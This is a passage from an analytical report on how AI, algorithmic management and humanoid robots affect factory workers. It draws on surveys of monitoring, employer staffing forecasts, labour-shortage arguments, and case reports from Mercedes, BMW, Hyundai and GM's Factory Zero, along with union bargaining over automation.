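The mental health results are also less encouraging than the study's conclusion suggests. People who worked with more AI, sensors and similar tools had more involvement, and people with more involvement were in a better mood. Together, these two links imply a gain in mood of about 0.12 standard deviations. But among people with the same involvement, skill use and pressure, those who worked with more of these tools felt worse by about 0.31 standard deviations. That estimate is as fragile as the one for smart factories, so AI's overall effect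 on mood remains unclear from this study.

A single survey also can't show which came first. A company that already trusts its workers may both consult them more and find it easier to introduce new technology. This survey found no link with pressure, whereas most AI users in the OECD survey reported a faster pace. Some of the difference is probably because the surveys asked different questions, since people can work faster without feeling under constant pressure.

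### How software manages a factory worker

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, monitor or assess work. Krzywdzinski (2024), in *Between control and participation*, divides it into setting goals, producing data and using the data. In a plant that assembles pumps, it might work like this:

1. Engineers set a target of 90 seconds per pump, or 300 pumps in a shift with 450 minutes of work.
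2. An assembler scans a barcode when starting each pump, and a sensor in the power screwdriver registers the last screw.
3. Software calculates the time for each pump and compares the assembler's running total with the target.
4. A tablet shows the assembler the next job and how far ahead or behind the total is.
5. If the total falls more than 5% behind, the software alerts a supervisor. At the end of the month it turns the totals into a score, which may affect the assembler's bonus.

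Suppose the assembler works exactly at the target speed but spends 30 minutes waiting for parts. The assembler then finishes 280 pumps in the shift, or 93% of the target, and the supervisor gets an alert. A supervisor who knows about the missing parts can ignore the alert. If the software sets bonuses automatically and doesn't subtract the wait, the assembler loses money because of a delay someone else caused.

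A barcode scanner and simple arithmetic are enough to do all this without AI. AI can extend the system, for example by recognising movements on camera or by setting targets from past performance. With targets set this way, a team that speeds up this month may face a higher target next month.

Krzywdzinski argues that managers, engineers, data scientists and workers negotiate over every stage, so the same scanner can lead to quite different jobs. One plant might use the scanner's data to find out why parts arrive late, while another might use it to rank assemblers. According to Green and colleagues, European data protection rules effectively prohibit management decisions made entirely by software.

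### How common algorithmic management is

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports on an OECD survey of 6,047 mid-level managers at firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The managers worked in many industries, so the results don't describe factories specifically. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90% of American managers said their firm used at least one of 15 kinds of algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

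In Europe, 69% of firms used software to give instructions, 67% to monitor work and 35% to evaluate workers. Across all six countries, 23% used it to reward good performance and 14% to penalise poor performance.

Other surveys give much lower figures. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), a European workplace survey put the share of firms at 14.5%, while the Eurobarometer opinion survey put the average at 51.3%. In the OECD's 2022 survey, about 7% of manufacturing workers said AI managed them.

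The definitions explain much of the gap. The OECD counted any software that took over part of a manager's work, even if it only collected data about workers, so an electronic time clock could be enough for a firm to be counted. The 7% figure covers only AI, and only workers who knew about it. A worker whose supervisor consults a software-generated ranking may not know it exists.

About two-thirds of the managers who used these tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, reported by 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Another 27% said the software's reasoning was hard to follow, and the same share said it did not adequately protect workers' health. These concerns deserve some weight because managers have little reason to criticise systems their own firms chose, and 60% said the tools improved their decisions.

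The limited evidence from factory workers is mixed. In the 2022 survey, 76% of manufacturing workers who said AI managed them reported a faster pace of work, compared with 78% of other AI users. They were less likely than other users to say AI had given them more control, whereas in finance, workers managed by AI were more likely to say so. These comparisons rest on at most a few hundred people across both sectors. The OECD's *AI and work* also reports that 56% of manufacturing workers whose employers used AI to collect data on them felt more pressure to perform, and 51% worried about their privacy.

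### A union's survey of Turkish metalworkers

The most detailed evidence on monitoring in factories comes from Turkey. Öngel (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Algorithmic Management in the Metal Industry*, surveyed 665 metalworkers at 109 workplaces in March 2026 for the United Metalworkers' Union. The union published the results and uses them to support its demands, so it has an interest in what they show. The union organises at all the workplaces surveyed, and participation was voluntary.

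Sixty-five percent of the workers said that digital systems recorded their output and pace. Twenty-four percent said that they had a performance score, and a third didn't know whether they had one. Of the 158 who knew they had a score, 101 said that it at least partly affected their pay, bonus or job security.

A third of the workers said pressure to work fast sometimes made them break safety rules. The statement they agreed with didn't mention software, so the pressure could equally have come from a supervisor or a bonus scheme. About a third (34%) said the pace and digital monitoring left them mentally exhausted, and 18% struggled to keep up with a pace set by software. Only 26% agreed that digital monitoring helps prevent accidents, a reason employers often give for installing it.

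Öngel combined the answers about pressure, safety and loss of skill into a score from 1 to 5, where a higher score means a worse experience. The average was 2.48, so workers tended to disagree with the complaints. About a quarter of workers scored above 3.

| System that workers said monitored them | Share of workers | Average score with it | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work orders and timing on a tablet | 15% | 2.72 | 2.43 |
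| Cameras | 17% | 2.67 | 2.44 |
| Performance scoring | 14% | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Screens or counters at the workstation | 35% | 2.50 | 2.46 |
| Turnstiles or card readers | 49% | 2.50 | 2.46 |

Only the differences for tablets and cameras are statistically significant. Workers monitored by several systems did not report clearly worse experiences than those monitored by one. Öngel suggests that systems cause more pressure when they are aimed at one person. A workstation screen shows a target for everyone who uses that station, while a tablet shows one worker the next task and the time allowed for it. A third of the workers with tablets said that their craft skills had lost value, compared with a fifth of those without. Workstation screens made no difference to that answer.

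This explanation is reasonable, but the differences are small, and performance scoring had no clear effect even though it also targets individuals. Workers at the same plant disagreed about which systems monitored them. Some may not have thought of a turnstile as monitoring, and those who already felt under pressure may have been more likely to notice a camera.

The strongest and most surprising result is that workers who said they knew exactly how the systems assessed them had a worse average score (3.23) than those who strongly disagreed that they knew (2.04). Öngel thinks that understanding a system makes workers more aware of its pressure, or that people under pressure try harder to understand it. A simpler explanation is that some people tend to agree with any survey statement. Nearly all the statements in the score were complaints, so such people would appear both well informed and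 unhappy. This would also explain why workers with worse scores were more likely to agree that monitoring prevents accidents, which would be odd if they were simply more critical of monitoring.

### Whether consultation helps

The Turkish workers' most common request of their union, made by 61%, was to find out what data employers collect and explain it to them. In the OECD's 2022 survey, Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023) found better outcomes for workers whose employers consulted them about AI or trained them to use it. The consultation and training may not be the cause, since good employers may also treat workers better in other ways. Nearly two-thirds of firms in the later survey of managers said they consulted workers about algorithmic management. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, objects in its response, *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent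 need for worker protections*, that these consultations mainly involved managers.

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, an OECD paper, describes an experiment at three German manufacturers that tested consultation more directly. Workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system while researchers varied its design to see how productivity and job quality changed. Workers, managers and works council representatives then agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the job. Their agreement shows that the two aims need not conflict. But nobody's bonus or job is at stake in a simulation, and managers at a real plant might be less willing to give up control when orders are late.

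## What manufacturers report and predict about staffing

Studies of pay, injuries and employment mostly describe machines that factories installed years ago, but employer surveys are much more recent. In 2026, most American manufacturers that used AI said it had not changed how many people they needed, but a growing share expected it to cut jobs by 2030. Many manufacturers also say they can't find enough workers, and if that is true, machines may be filling vacant jobs rather than displacing workers.

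### What has happened so far

The broadest international survey found slightly more firms cutting jobs because of AI than adding them. In late 2025, S&P Global, a financial data company, asked firms in its purchasing managers' surveys about AI. Senior executives answer these surveys, which cover more than 40 economies (S&P Global, *Impact of AI investment on performance and labor dynamics*, 2025). *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports that, across the private sector, the share of firms with AI-related job losses over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share with gains. The gap was 7 points in manufacturing and 6 in services. The paper doesn't explain why both sectors' gaps are larger than the overall gap, so the 2-point difference between manufacturing and the private sector as a whole may mean little.

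A year earlier, job losses and gains had balanced. Part of the change may come from the inclusion of China. S&P Global did not ask firms there about AI in 2024, and in 2025 more of them reported cuts than gains.

These figures count the firms that changed staffing, rather than the jobs gained or lost. Suppose 12 of 100 manufacturers cut staff because of AI and 5 add some, a gap of 7 points. If each of the 12 cuts one job and each of the 5 adds ten, employment rises by 38. The true effect could also be worse than the gap suggests, because large firms reported a gap of 8 points and employ many people each. Across all industries, 11% of the roles that firms said AI had made redundant were in production and manufacturing, compared with 23% in administration.

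Surveys by regional US Federal Reserve banks show even less change. According to the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), 51% of manufacturers in New York and northern New Jersey used AI in August 2026, about twice the share a year before. None had laid off workers or hired more because of AI in the previous six months. A few had hired fewer than they otherwise would have, and more than 20% of those using AI had retrained staff.

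In Texas, 4 of the 40 surveyed manufacturers that used AI in May 2026 said it had slightly reduced their need for workers, and none said it had increased that need, according to the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026). The work AI had replaced was in the office. A plastics manufacturer listed order processing, accounts payable and engineering, and a printing company listed some art and communication work. Another manufacturer planned to give AI to everyone except production staff by the end of the year.

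At the typical manufacturer using AI in the New York survey, only 7% of workers used it, and more than nine in ten manufacturers described their investment as minimal to modest. This limited use probably explains much of the difference between manufacturers' reports on staffing and McElheran and colleagues' finding that AI initially reduced headcount at American plants.

Managers also have no comparable plant without robots or AI against which to judge how the technology changed their staffing. The Census Bureau (2025) found that businesses adopting robotics or AI most often reported no change in their number of workers, whereas event studies usually find that firms grow after they buy robots. Both findings can be right if managers attribute the extra jobs to new orders, even when robots helped win those orders.

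### Growing without hiring

A plant can reduce its demand for labour without dismissing anyone. Many of the manufacturers interviewed for Manufacturers Alliance's *The Great Acceleration* (2026) said their first goal was to grow with the staff they already had. The report draws on a survey of about 100 operations leaders at medium-sized and large manufacturers, and almost 40 interviews with executives and technology specialists. It gives no headcount forecast.

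Suppose a plant with 100 workers wins enough orders to need 110, but AI lets the existing staff do the extra work. Its manager can truthfully report no job losses, even though the plant would have hired ten more people without AI.

In response to AI's effect on their workforce, 78% of the companies surveyed were training staff, but only 21% offered job rotation, redeployment or support for displaced workers. One manufacturer's leaders told staff that AI would not replace them, but "we will replace you if you don't learn how to use AI". Manufacturers Alliance is an industry association, and its supporters include Roland Berger, a consultancy whose partners are among the experts quoted. The interviews are better evidence of what companies intend than of what happens to their workers.

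Learning to use AI has not yet brought many factory employees higher pay. Of the 40 manufacturers using AI in the Texas survey, 70% said it made the employees who used it more productive, but only one said those employees' wages had grown faster as a result.

### Forecasts for 2030

Manufacturers have become more likely to predict job cuts. The Manufacturing Leadership Council, a division of the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), has asked three times how AI will affect headcount by 2030. The results appeared in *The Future of Industrial AI in Manufacturing* (2023), *Manufacturers See AI as a “Game-Changer” as They Ramp Up Investments* (August 2024) and the council's *Survey* on generative AI (April 2026). The last two dates come from the council's list of publications, *MLC Research*.

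| Expected effect of AI on headcount by 2030 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 21% | 36% | 47% |
| No effect | 45% | 47% | 36% |
| Rise | 32% | 7% | at most 17% |

The last figure in the table is the remainder after the other two answers, so it includes any respondents who did not know. The 2026 question asked specifically about factory and plant staff, while the earlier ones asked about the workforce in general. The mix of respondents may also have changed between surveys. More than 260 senior manufacturing executives took part in 2023, according to West Monroe's *The Future of Industrial AI in Manufacturing* (2023), but the council's articles on the later surveys don't give the number of participants. West Monroe sponsored the first survey with EY, Infor and NTT DATA, all of which sell software or advice to manufacturers.

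Even so, the shift towards expecting cuts is large, and the Texas survey found a similar pattern. Among manufacturers using AI there, 10% had needed fewer workers so far, but 30% expected to need fewer over the next few years and 5% expected to need more.

The council reported in 2023 that 95% of companies expected to retrain or reassign some of their workforce because of AI, but that figure includes the 10% who answered "don't know". The council had asked companies what percentage of the workers displaced by AI they would retrain or reassign. The most common answer was 5–10%, and only 13% of companies said more than 20%. Taken literally, these answers mean that most companies expected to find new roles for only a small minority of displaced workers. Some executives probably gave a percentage of their whole workforce instead, which is how the council interpreted the results.

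In 2023, 65% of companies had no dedicated budget for AI training, and in 2026 just over half still had none.

Forecasts for the next year are much milder. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 American financial executives around the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). Scaled up to the whole economy, the answers imply that AI would remove about 58,000 jobs from manufacturing and construction in 2026, with a margin of error running from a loss of 124,000 to a gain of 9,000. Even if all 58,000 were factory jobs, they would be less than half a percent of all factory jobs.

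Many of the jobs that manufacturers expect AI to cut may be office jobs. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that American manufacturers surveyed in March 2026 expected AI to reduce their need for workers with college degrees by 1.0% over twelve months. They planned to spend nearly $900 per employee on AI in 2026, less than half the average for all firms.

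Barrero and colleagues think such forecasts are too pessimistic about total employment, because they leave out companies that don't exist yet and the extra demand that higher productivity creates. But executives may also overlook how AI will help their competitors. If two rival valve makers each forecast steady headcounts because they expect AI to win them orders from the other, at least one forecast will be wrong.

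### The labour-shortage argument

Many employers argue that automation fills jobs they can't find people for. Suppose a production line needs ten workers but the plant can recruit only eight. If the line can't run with two stations empty, the plant loses orders and the eight workers may lose their jobs. Putting robots at the two empty stations would displace nobody and could save those eight jobs.

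Manufacturers describe difficulty hiring and keeping workers. The plastics manufacturer in the Texas survey said it struggled to keep production workers, especially younger ones, even though it warned candidates about overtime and summer working conditions. A maker of heavy industrial goods told Manufacturers Alliance that it did not measure its returns from AI, partly because "I can't hire fast enough to get the work done". The Manufacturing Leadership Council cites an official estimate of 693,000 unfilled manufacturing jobs in March 2023, about one for every 19 people employed in the sector.

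Retirements could make recruitment harder. Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute project that growth, retirements and people moving to other occupations will create 2.3 million openings for technicians across American industries between 2025 and 2030. Technician occupations employed about 4.5 million people in 2025. Factories already employ 47% more industrial machinery mechanics than in 2010, and the two organizations expect factories' technician workforce to grow six times as fast as production jobs.

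The projection is weaker evidence of a shortage than it may seem. It counts jobs that employers will need to fill, and most openings get filled. The 2.3 million openings also include jobs for technicians in construction, retail and government. Deloitte extrapolates from each occupation's growth between 2010 and 2025, but part of that growth was a recovery that may not be repeated, because American factories had lost a third of their jobs in the decade before 2010.

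Even if the projection is right, it doesn't support the claim that robots fill unwanted jobs, because robots mostly take over production work and need technicians to maintain them. A shortage of technicians is a better reason to expand training, or to use AI that helps beginners diagnose faults, than to install more welding robots.

### Vacancies, hiring and pay

Official figures show that factories hired fast enough in April 2026 to fill 693,000 posts in a little over two months. The comparison is rough, because the vacancy figure dates from 2023 and some posts are much harder to fill than others. But almost as many people left as joined in April, so many employers seem to have more trouble keeping workers than finding them.

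Recent hiring is also hard to explain by a general shortage of workers. In a business survey for June 2026, American factory output grew at its fastest rate since July 2021, yet factory employment fell by the most since May 2020, according to NAM's *Manufacturing PMI Reaches 49-Month High, but Factory Hiring Drops*. The article links the job cuts to worries about rising input costs. The official count of factory jobs, however, rose slightly over the year to November. Manufacturers' main concern in NAM's *Q2 2026 Manufacturers’ Outlook Survey* (2026) was the cost of raw materials. Hiring plans were also weak internationally. In February they matched their lowest level on record outside the pandemic and were muted in both manufacturing and services (S&P Global, 2026).

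Critics reply that a shortage at the going wage may only mean that pay is too low. Suppose a plant has work for 100 people and pays $22 an hour, close to the American median for team assemblers. If it finds only 80 workers at that wage, the manager may report that nobody wants the other 20 jobs, even though the plant could fill them by paying $25.

The manager may still have a good reason not to raise pay. Employing 80 people at $22 an hour costs $1,760 an hour, while employing 100 at $25 costs $2,500. Because the existing workers would get the raise too, the last 20 workers would cost the plant an extra $740 an hour, or $37 each. If robots could do each of these 20 jobs for $30 an hour, the plant would save money by buying them, even though people would do the work for $25. The robots would fill empty posts, but they would also let the plant avoid giving 80 people a raise.

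Raising pay doesn't solve every shortage. A mechanic may need years of training, so a plant that offers higher pay will at first mostly attract mechanics from other plants. Higher pay can also encourage automation, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in studying minimum wage increases.

The best test of whether low pay explains a shortage is whether pay in hard-to-fill jobs rises faster than pay for similar work elsewhere. Pay levels alone can't settle the question, but median pay for team assemblers in 2025 was about a quarter below the average for factory production workers in April 2026. Low pay therefore more plausibly explains shortages of assemblers than shortages of experienced mechanics.

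### When ageing prompts automation

The same robot can affect workers differently depending on why a plant buys it. Suppose two plants each employ 100 people. At the first, 20 workers retire and the plant can't replace them, so it installs robots to do their work. The robots protect the jobs of the remaining 80 workers, because the plant would otherwise have to cut output. The second plant has all the workers it needs and installs the same robots to cut costs. Unless its orders grow, 20 people lose their jobs, leaving it with 80 workers as well.

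Ageing also makes workers scarce, which would normally raise pay. Robots limit that rise, so the remaining workers at the first plant keep their jobs but may miss out on a raise. Fewer factory jobs may also be open to young people, as Dauth and colleagues found in Germany.

South Korea, Germany and Japan have old or quickly ageing populations and many robots per worker. Ageing may be one reason they have so many robots, but all three also make many cars and electronic goods, which robots are well suited to producing. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of ageing by comparing countries.

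The jobs that retiring workers leave are rarely the ones that machines can do. A plant may lose its electricians to retirement while the robots it can buy do the work of its welders. If those robots arrive five years before the welders planned to retire, the welders face the same risks as workers at a plant that automates to cut costs, and they have little time to benefit from retraining. In Denmark, older production workers lost more from robots than younger ones did.

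Some retirements result from automation. Bessen and colleagues found that established workers at Dutch firms became more likely to retire early after their firm automated. An employer could count such departures as evidence of an ageing workforce, although some of those workers would have stayed if the firm had not automated.

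## Case reports: AI-guided robots in car plants and the bargaining over them

Reports from individual plants add to what managers say about staffing in surveys by describing which machine arrived, what it does and who objected. Most of the detailed reports in 2026 came from carmakers. Several carmakers were testing AI-guided robots, but only on narrow tasks. The year's best-known dispute over robots and layoffs, at a General Motors (GM) plant in Detroit, may not have involved AI.

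### What a learned model changes

A conventional robot follows a fixed path, so somebody has to lay out a heap of metal brackets before it can pick them up. A vision-language-action model instead takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, calculates the robot's next movements, and repeats this as the scene changes. If a bracket slips, the next image shows its new position and the robot can try again. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, pairs such a model with a second one that keeps track of the steps in a job. Adapting the system to a different robot body takes a few hours of data.

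Picking loose parts out of bins is still mostly done by hand because no two heaps are alike. A robot that can do it competes with material handlers, one of the groups that lost jobs in American regions with many older robots.

Fine handwork is still difficult. The success rates below all come from Google DeepMind's own tests. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports the rates for the July 2026 model, and *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports those for the November model.

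| Task | Model | Success rate | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking an object from a shelf | July | 76% | not reported |
| Picking an object from the floor | July | 46% | not reported |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | July | 92% | not reported |
| Screwing in a light bulb | July | 36% | not reported |
| Closing a toolbox lid | November | 93% | 0% |
| Taking down a hanging cup | November | 75% | 29% |
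| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | November | 52% | 0% |

The gap between the two light-bulb tasks suggests that final assembly will be hard to automate soon, because putting a car together involves far more screwing in than unscrewing. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* also lists slow movement and inefficient learning among the July model's weaknesses. But performance on one task rose from 0% to 93% between two models, so such weaknesses can shrink quickly.

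### The test on Mercedes-Benz lines

Google DeepMind announced the newer model on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. Its main factory test was on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

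Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had markedly improved the model and that performance fell only slightly on the real line (宋, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 points out in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the test lasted or how fast the line ran. Without the robot's speed, nobody outside the companies can compare its cost per bracket with a worker's.

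Whether 96% is good enough depends on what happens to the other 4%. Suppose the figure applies to each bracket and a robot picks 60 an hour. It then fails about once every 25 minutes. If it notices its failures and a person needs two minutes to correct each one, that person could look after about ten robots. If it doesn't notice, a container of ten brackets has a one-in-three chance of holding a mistake:

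1 − 0.96^10 = 0.34

Someone would then have to check every container, which might take nearly as long as filling it. Robots with the same success rate could therefore remove most of the packing jobs on a line or hardly any.

### Pilots, plans and shipments

BMW has a longer record with humanoids. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that robots from the American company Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots did only this task, and together they loaded roughly 380 parts per weekday. Figure has since retired them.

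BMW then began a pilot at its Leipzig plant with AEON, a humanoid from the Swedish company Hexagon, for work on batteries and vehicle components. BMW says it wants to "relieve employees and further improve working conditions". King (2026) gives the opposite interpretation in the headline, *BMW Wants To Replace Factory Workers With Human-Shaped Robots*, but also notes that the robots are less autonomous than people might assume. Nobody has published staffing figures for the work AEON does, so there is little evidence yet for either interpretation.

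| Company | Robot | Factory task | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Apollo 2 | Sorting brackets into containers | Proof of concept |
| BMW, Spartanburg | Figure 02 | Loading sheet-metal parts | Ended after 11 months |
| BMW, Leipzig | AEON | Battery and component production | Pilot |
| Schaeffler, a parts maker | Digit | Moving storage boxes | Commercial use |
| Tesla | Optimus | Repetitive or dangerous work | Early production |
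| Hyundai | Atlas | Putting parts in order for the line | Planned from 2028 |

*Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Tesla says it has started making its Optimus humanoid on a former car line in Fremont, California. In October Elon Musk told investors that raising output to 20,000 robots a week would take a year or more, and that sales to other companies would probably begin around the end of 2027. That output would be about a million robots a year, but the market research firm IDC expects all makers together to ship only a little over 750,000 humanoids a year by 2030. Either Tesla is too optimistic or IDC is too cautious. Musk's earlier admission that Tesla had automated too much is a reason to suspect that Tesla is too optimistic.

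Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas robot. In January 2026, Hyundai announced that Atlas would start work at its plant in Georgia in 2028, first putting parts in order for the line and, from 2030, assembling components. Assembly is much more ambitious because it requires the kind of handwork at which learned models still often fail.

Most humanoids are not in factories. According to the IDC figures that Sellers reports, makers shipped close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 70% went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. The other 7,500 or so went into practical work of all kinds, including warehouse work. Factories worldwide installed over 600,000 conventional industrial robots in 2025, so humanoids can hardly have affected total factory employment so far.

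But humanoids are spreading quickly from that low base. Only about 16% of the 18,500 shipped in 2025, or about 3,000, went into practical work. Judging by the half-year figure for 2026, the annual pace has since risen about fivefold.

The average price of about $29,600 is less than a year's pay for an American team assembler, but it is a poor guide to what a factory would pay because it includes machines sold to schools and exhibitors and leaves out installation, maintenance and supervision. Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, charges employers about $500,000 to test it in their own operations. The research firm Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in full use in manufacturing or supply chains by 2028.

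### Factory Zero: robots after layoffs

GM's Factory Zero in Detroit builds only electric vehicles. In June 2026 James Cotton, who leads the plant's branch of the United Auto Workers (UAW), said that GM had added about 50 collaborative robots to the assembly line. The robots, made by the Japanese company Fanuc, work alongside people to attach body panels. GM had laid off more than 1,000 people at the plant, and some headlines reported that 50 robots had replaced them.

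Reports disagree on how long after the layoffs GM added the robots. Carscoops' *GM Added 50 Robots To A Plant Where It Just Laid Off* says "weeks after", while the local radio station Cars 108's *GM Adds Robots to Michigan Plant After 1,000+ Layoffs* says months. McGiff (2026), in *Outrage as GM sidelines 1,000 workers at Detroit flagship plant*, describes the layoffs as if they had happened that same June. A gap of months fits the dated events best.

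| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The federal tax credit for buyers of new electric cars ends |
| October 2025 | GM scales back its electric-vehicle plans and announces the layoffs |
| April 2026 | GM pauses production at the plant and sends 1,300 workers home |
| June 2026 | The union objects to the robots, and GM confirms that it recently added dozens |

Cotton says the robots are taking his members' jobs, and the union has filed grievances, which are formal complaints under its contract. It also worries about machines working so close to people. GM says the robots are not replacements. It says they take over physically demanding work, improve safety and keep the plant competitive, and that the affected workers are on temporary layoff.

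Weak demand for electric vehicles is enough to explain the layoffs. GM cut shifts and stopped production several times because it could not sell enough of what the plant makes, so it would have needed fewer workers even with its old equipment. Fifty robots are also too few to have replaced 1,000 workers, since each would have had to do the work of 20 people. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that an industrial robot does the work of about three people, so 50 robots would replace about 150. That is probably too high here, because collaborative robots usually move more slowly than conventional ones.

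Even if GM laid people off because of weak demand, the robots could still eliminate jobs. Suppose that orders recover, and that a full shift would need 1,000 people with the old equipment but only 900 with the new. GM would recall 900, and the "temporary layoff" would become permanent for the last 100 people on the recall list. The robots would have eliminated those 100 jobs, even though nobody lost a job on the day they arrived and the company could still truthfully attribute the layoffs to demand.

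To find out, researchers would need labour hours per vehicle before and after the robots arrived, at similar levels of output, and ideally the same figures from a similar plant without them. GM has not published such figures. Marick Masters, a professor at Wayne State University, estimates that the labour needed to build a vehicle has fallen by 50% to 70% since the 1980s. This fits Cotton's fear about the long run, though part of the fall may have come from carmakers moving work to suppliers.

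The case is also weak evidence about AI, because the reports don't mention a learned model. They call the machines collaborative robots, and many robots of this type follow a fixed program.

### When people took work back

Factories sometimes give robots' work back to people. In 2016 Mercedes told Bloomberg that it was replacing some large robots on its Sindelfingen lines with people, because the robots couldn't cope with the number of options that customers ordered. Workers could switch to a new variant over a weekend, while reprogramming the robots took weeks. Ten years later, Sindelfingen was one of the two plants that tested Apollo 2. Learned models are meant to fix the inflexibility that led Mercedes to bring people back, so the 2016 reversal doesn't show that people will keep the work.

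Wilk, Putre and colleagues (2026), in *Ford Engineers Beat AI, and Unions Are Finding Their Groove*, count a more recent case, quality control at Ford, as a win for people over software. The case concerns engineers, who are valued for working out why defects occur, rather than the inspectors who find them or the assemblers who build the parts. A carmaker could well need more experienced engineers and fewer inspectors at the same time.

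Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Ford CEO sees blue-collar workers using AI as a 'companion'* that Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, expects AI to reach factory trades mainly as a "companion" that helps people do more complex work. More than 10,000 of Ford's 56,000 UAW members are electricians, mechanics and other skilled tradespeople, and their work is shifting from maintaining conveyors to repairing robots. Automation is upgrading these jobs, but this example leaves out the other 46,000 or so members, many of whom do the production work that the robots are meant to do.

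### What unions have asked for and what they have

At the UAW's convention in June 2026, its president, Shawn Fain, described AI and robots as a threat to factory jobs. Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* reports that the union wants workers to share in the gains from higher productivity, and that it wants guarantees that new technology won't simply mean fewer jobs. Carmakers reply that automation protects investment in their plants by keeping them competitive, particularly against Chinese rivals.

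So far these are only demands, and the UAW's contracts with the Detroit carmakers run until 2028. The current GM agreement has a passage on the "Implementation of Advanced Technologies", but it did not keep the robots out of Factory Zero, and Masters thinks the union will have to address its wording more forcefully. The UAW also asked for a 32-hour week at full pay in the 2023 talks, but settled without it.

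The union's argument about who gets the gains goes beyond robots. When GM announced a $20 billion share buyback in October 2026, Fain complained that the company was investing only half as much in factories and equipment (Mayhugh, 2026, *Statement from UAW President Shawn Fain on Corporate Greed at GM*). This is in some tension with the union's complaint about robots, since new factory equipment includes them. A union can consistently want both investment and a say over it, but it can't assume that all spending on machinery benefits its members.

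In January 2026, soon after Hyundai announced its plans for Atlas, its South Korean union said that no such robot could enter its workplaces without an agreement between labour and management. The union had asked for a four-and-a-half-day week the year before. A veto would give it more power than the UAW has, but Hyundai plans to use Atlas first in Georgia, where the Korean union represents no workers. If robots make the Georgia plant cheaper to run, Hyundai could move production there without bringing the robots into a Korean factory.

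German workers have legal rights that don't depend on winning a strike. They can elect a works council, which represents everyone at the plant, whether or not they belong to a union. The council can't simply forbid a robot, but the employer must inform and consult it about planned equipment, including AI, and needs its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers. If a change in the work leaves people without the skills they need, the council has a say in their training. If many will lose their jobs, it can usually insist on a plan to compensate them.

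Bargaining can also secure a job guarantee. In December 2024 Volkswagen agreed to rule out compulsory redundancies until the end of 2030, and the workers' side accepted the loss of more than 35,000 jobs through retirement and voluntary departures. Weak sales and high costs prompted the deal, so it is not an example of a successful response to robots.

### Which measures have evidence behind them

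No study has compared carmakers that signed a technology agreement with similar ones that did not. The evidence on each measure comes mostly from research on older robots or on training in general.

| Measure | Where unions stand | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and consultation | A legal right in Germany; Hyundai's union wants a veto | Workers report better outcomes where employers consult them, but such employers may be better in other ways |
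| Retraining | German works councils have a say | Some sectoral courses raised pay in randomised trials, but few participants were displaced factory workers |
| Job guarantees | Volkswagen until 2030; a UAW demand | Workers stayed at their plants more often in strongly unionised parts of Germany as robots spread |
| Shorter hours | The UAW sought them in 2023 and did not win them | Studies of factory robots have not tested them |
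| A share of the gains | A UAW demand | Labour's share fell at French and Dutch firms that bought robots; whether bargaining can prevent this is untested |

The evidence for job guarantees is the most relevant, because it comes from places in Germany where robots were installed. But a guarantee protects only the people who hold jobs now, and the young people who might have filled those jobs later have no vote in the bargaining. Volkswagen's agreement lets posts disappear as people leave, and Dauth and colleagues found that most of the factory jobs lost to robots in Germany were jobs that young people never got.

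Shorter hours spread the remaining work among more people, but they can cancel the employer's savings from robots. If robots cut the labour needed at a 100-person plant by 10% and output stays the same, the plant can employ 90 people for 40 hours a week or all 100 for 36. If all 100 keep their full weekly pay, the company saves nothing on wages. Employers are therefore likely to agree to shorter hours only if sales grow or workers accept less pay. Volkswagen's four-day week of 1994, for example, cut hours from 36 to 28.8 a week and lowered annual pay to avoid about 30,000 dismissals.

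A share of the gains may do little for the workers who lose most. If each of 50 robots saved a company $30,000 a year, and a union won half of that for the 1,000 remaining workers, each would receive $750 a year. Someone who lost a $55,000 job to those robots would get nothing unless the agreement also covered people who had left. At Factory Zero, the choice between a larger bonus for current workers and a right of recall for laid-off workers would divide the union's members.
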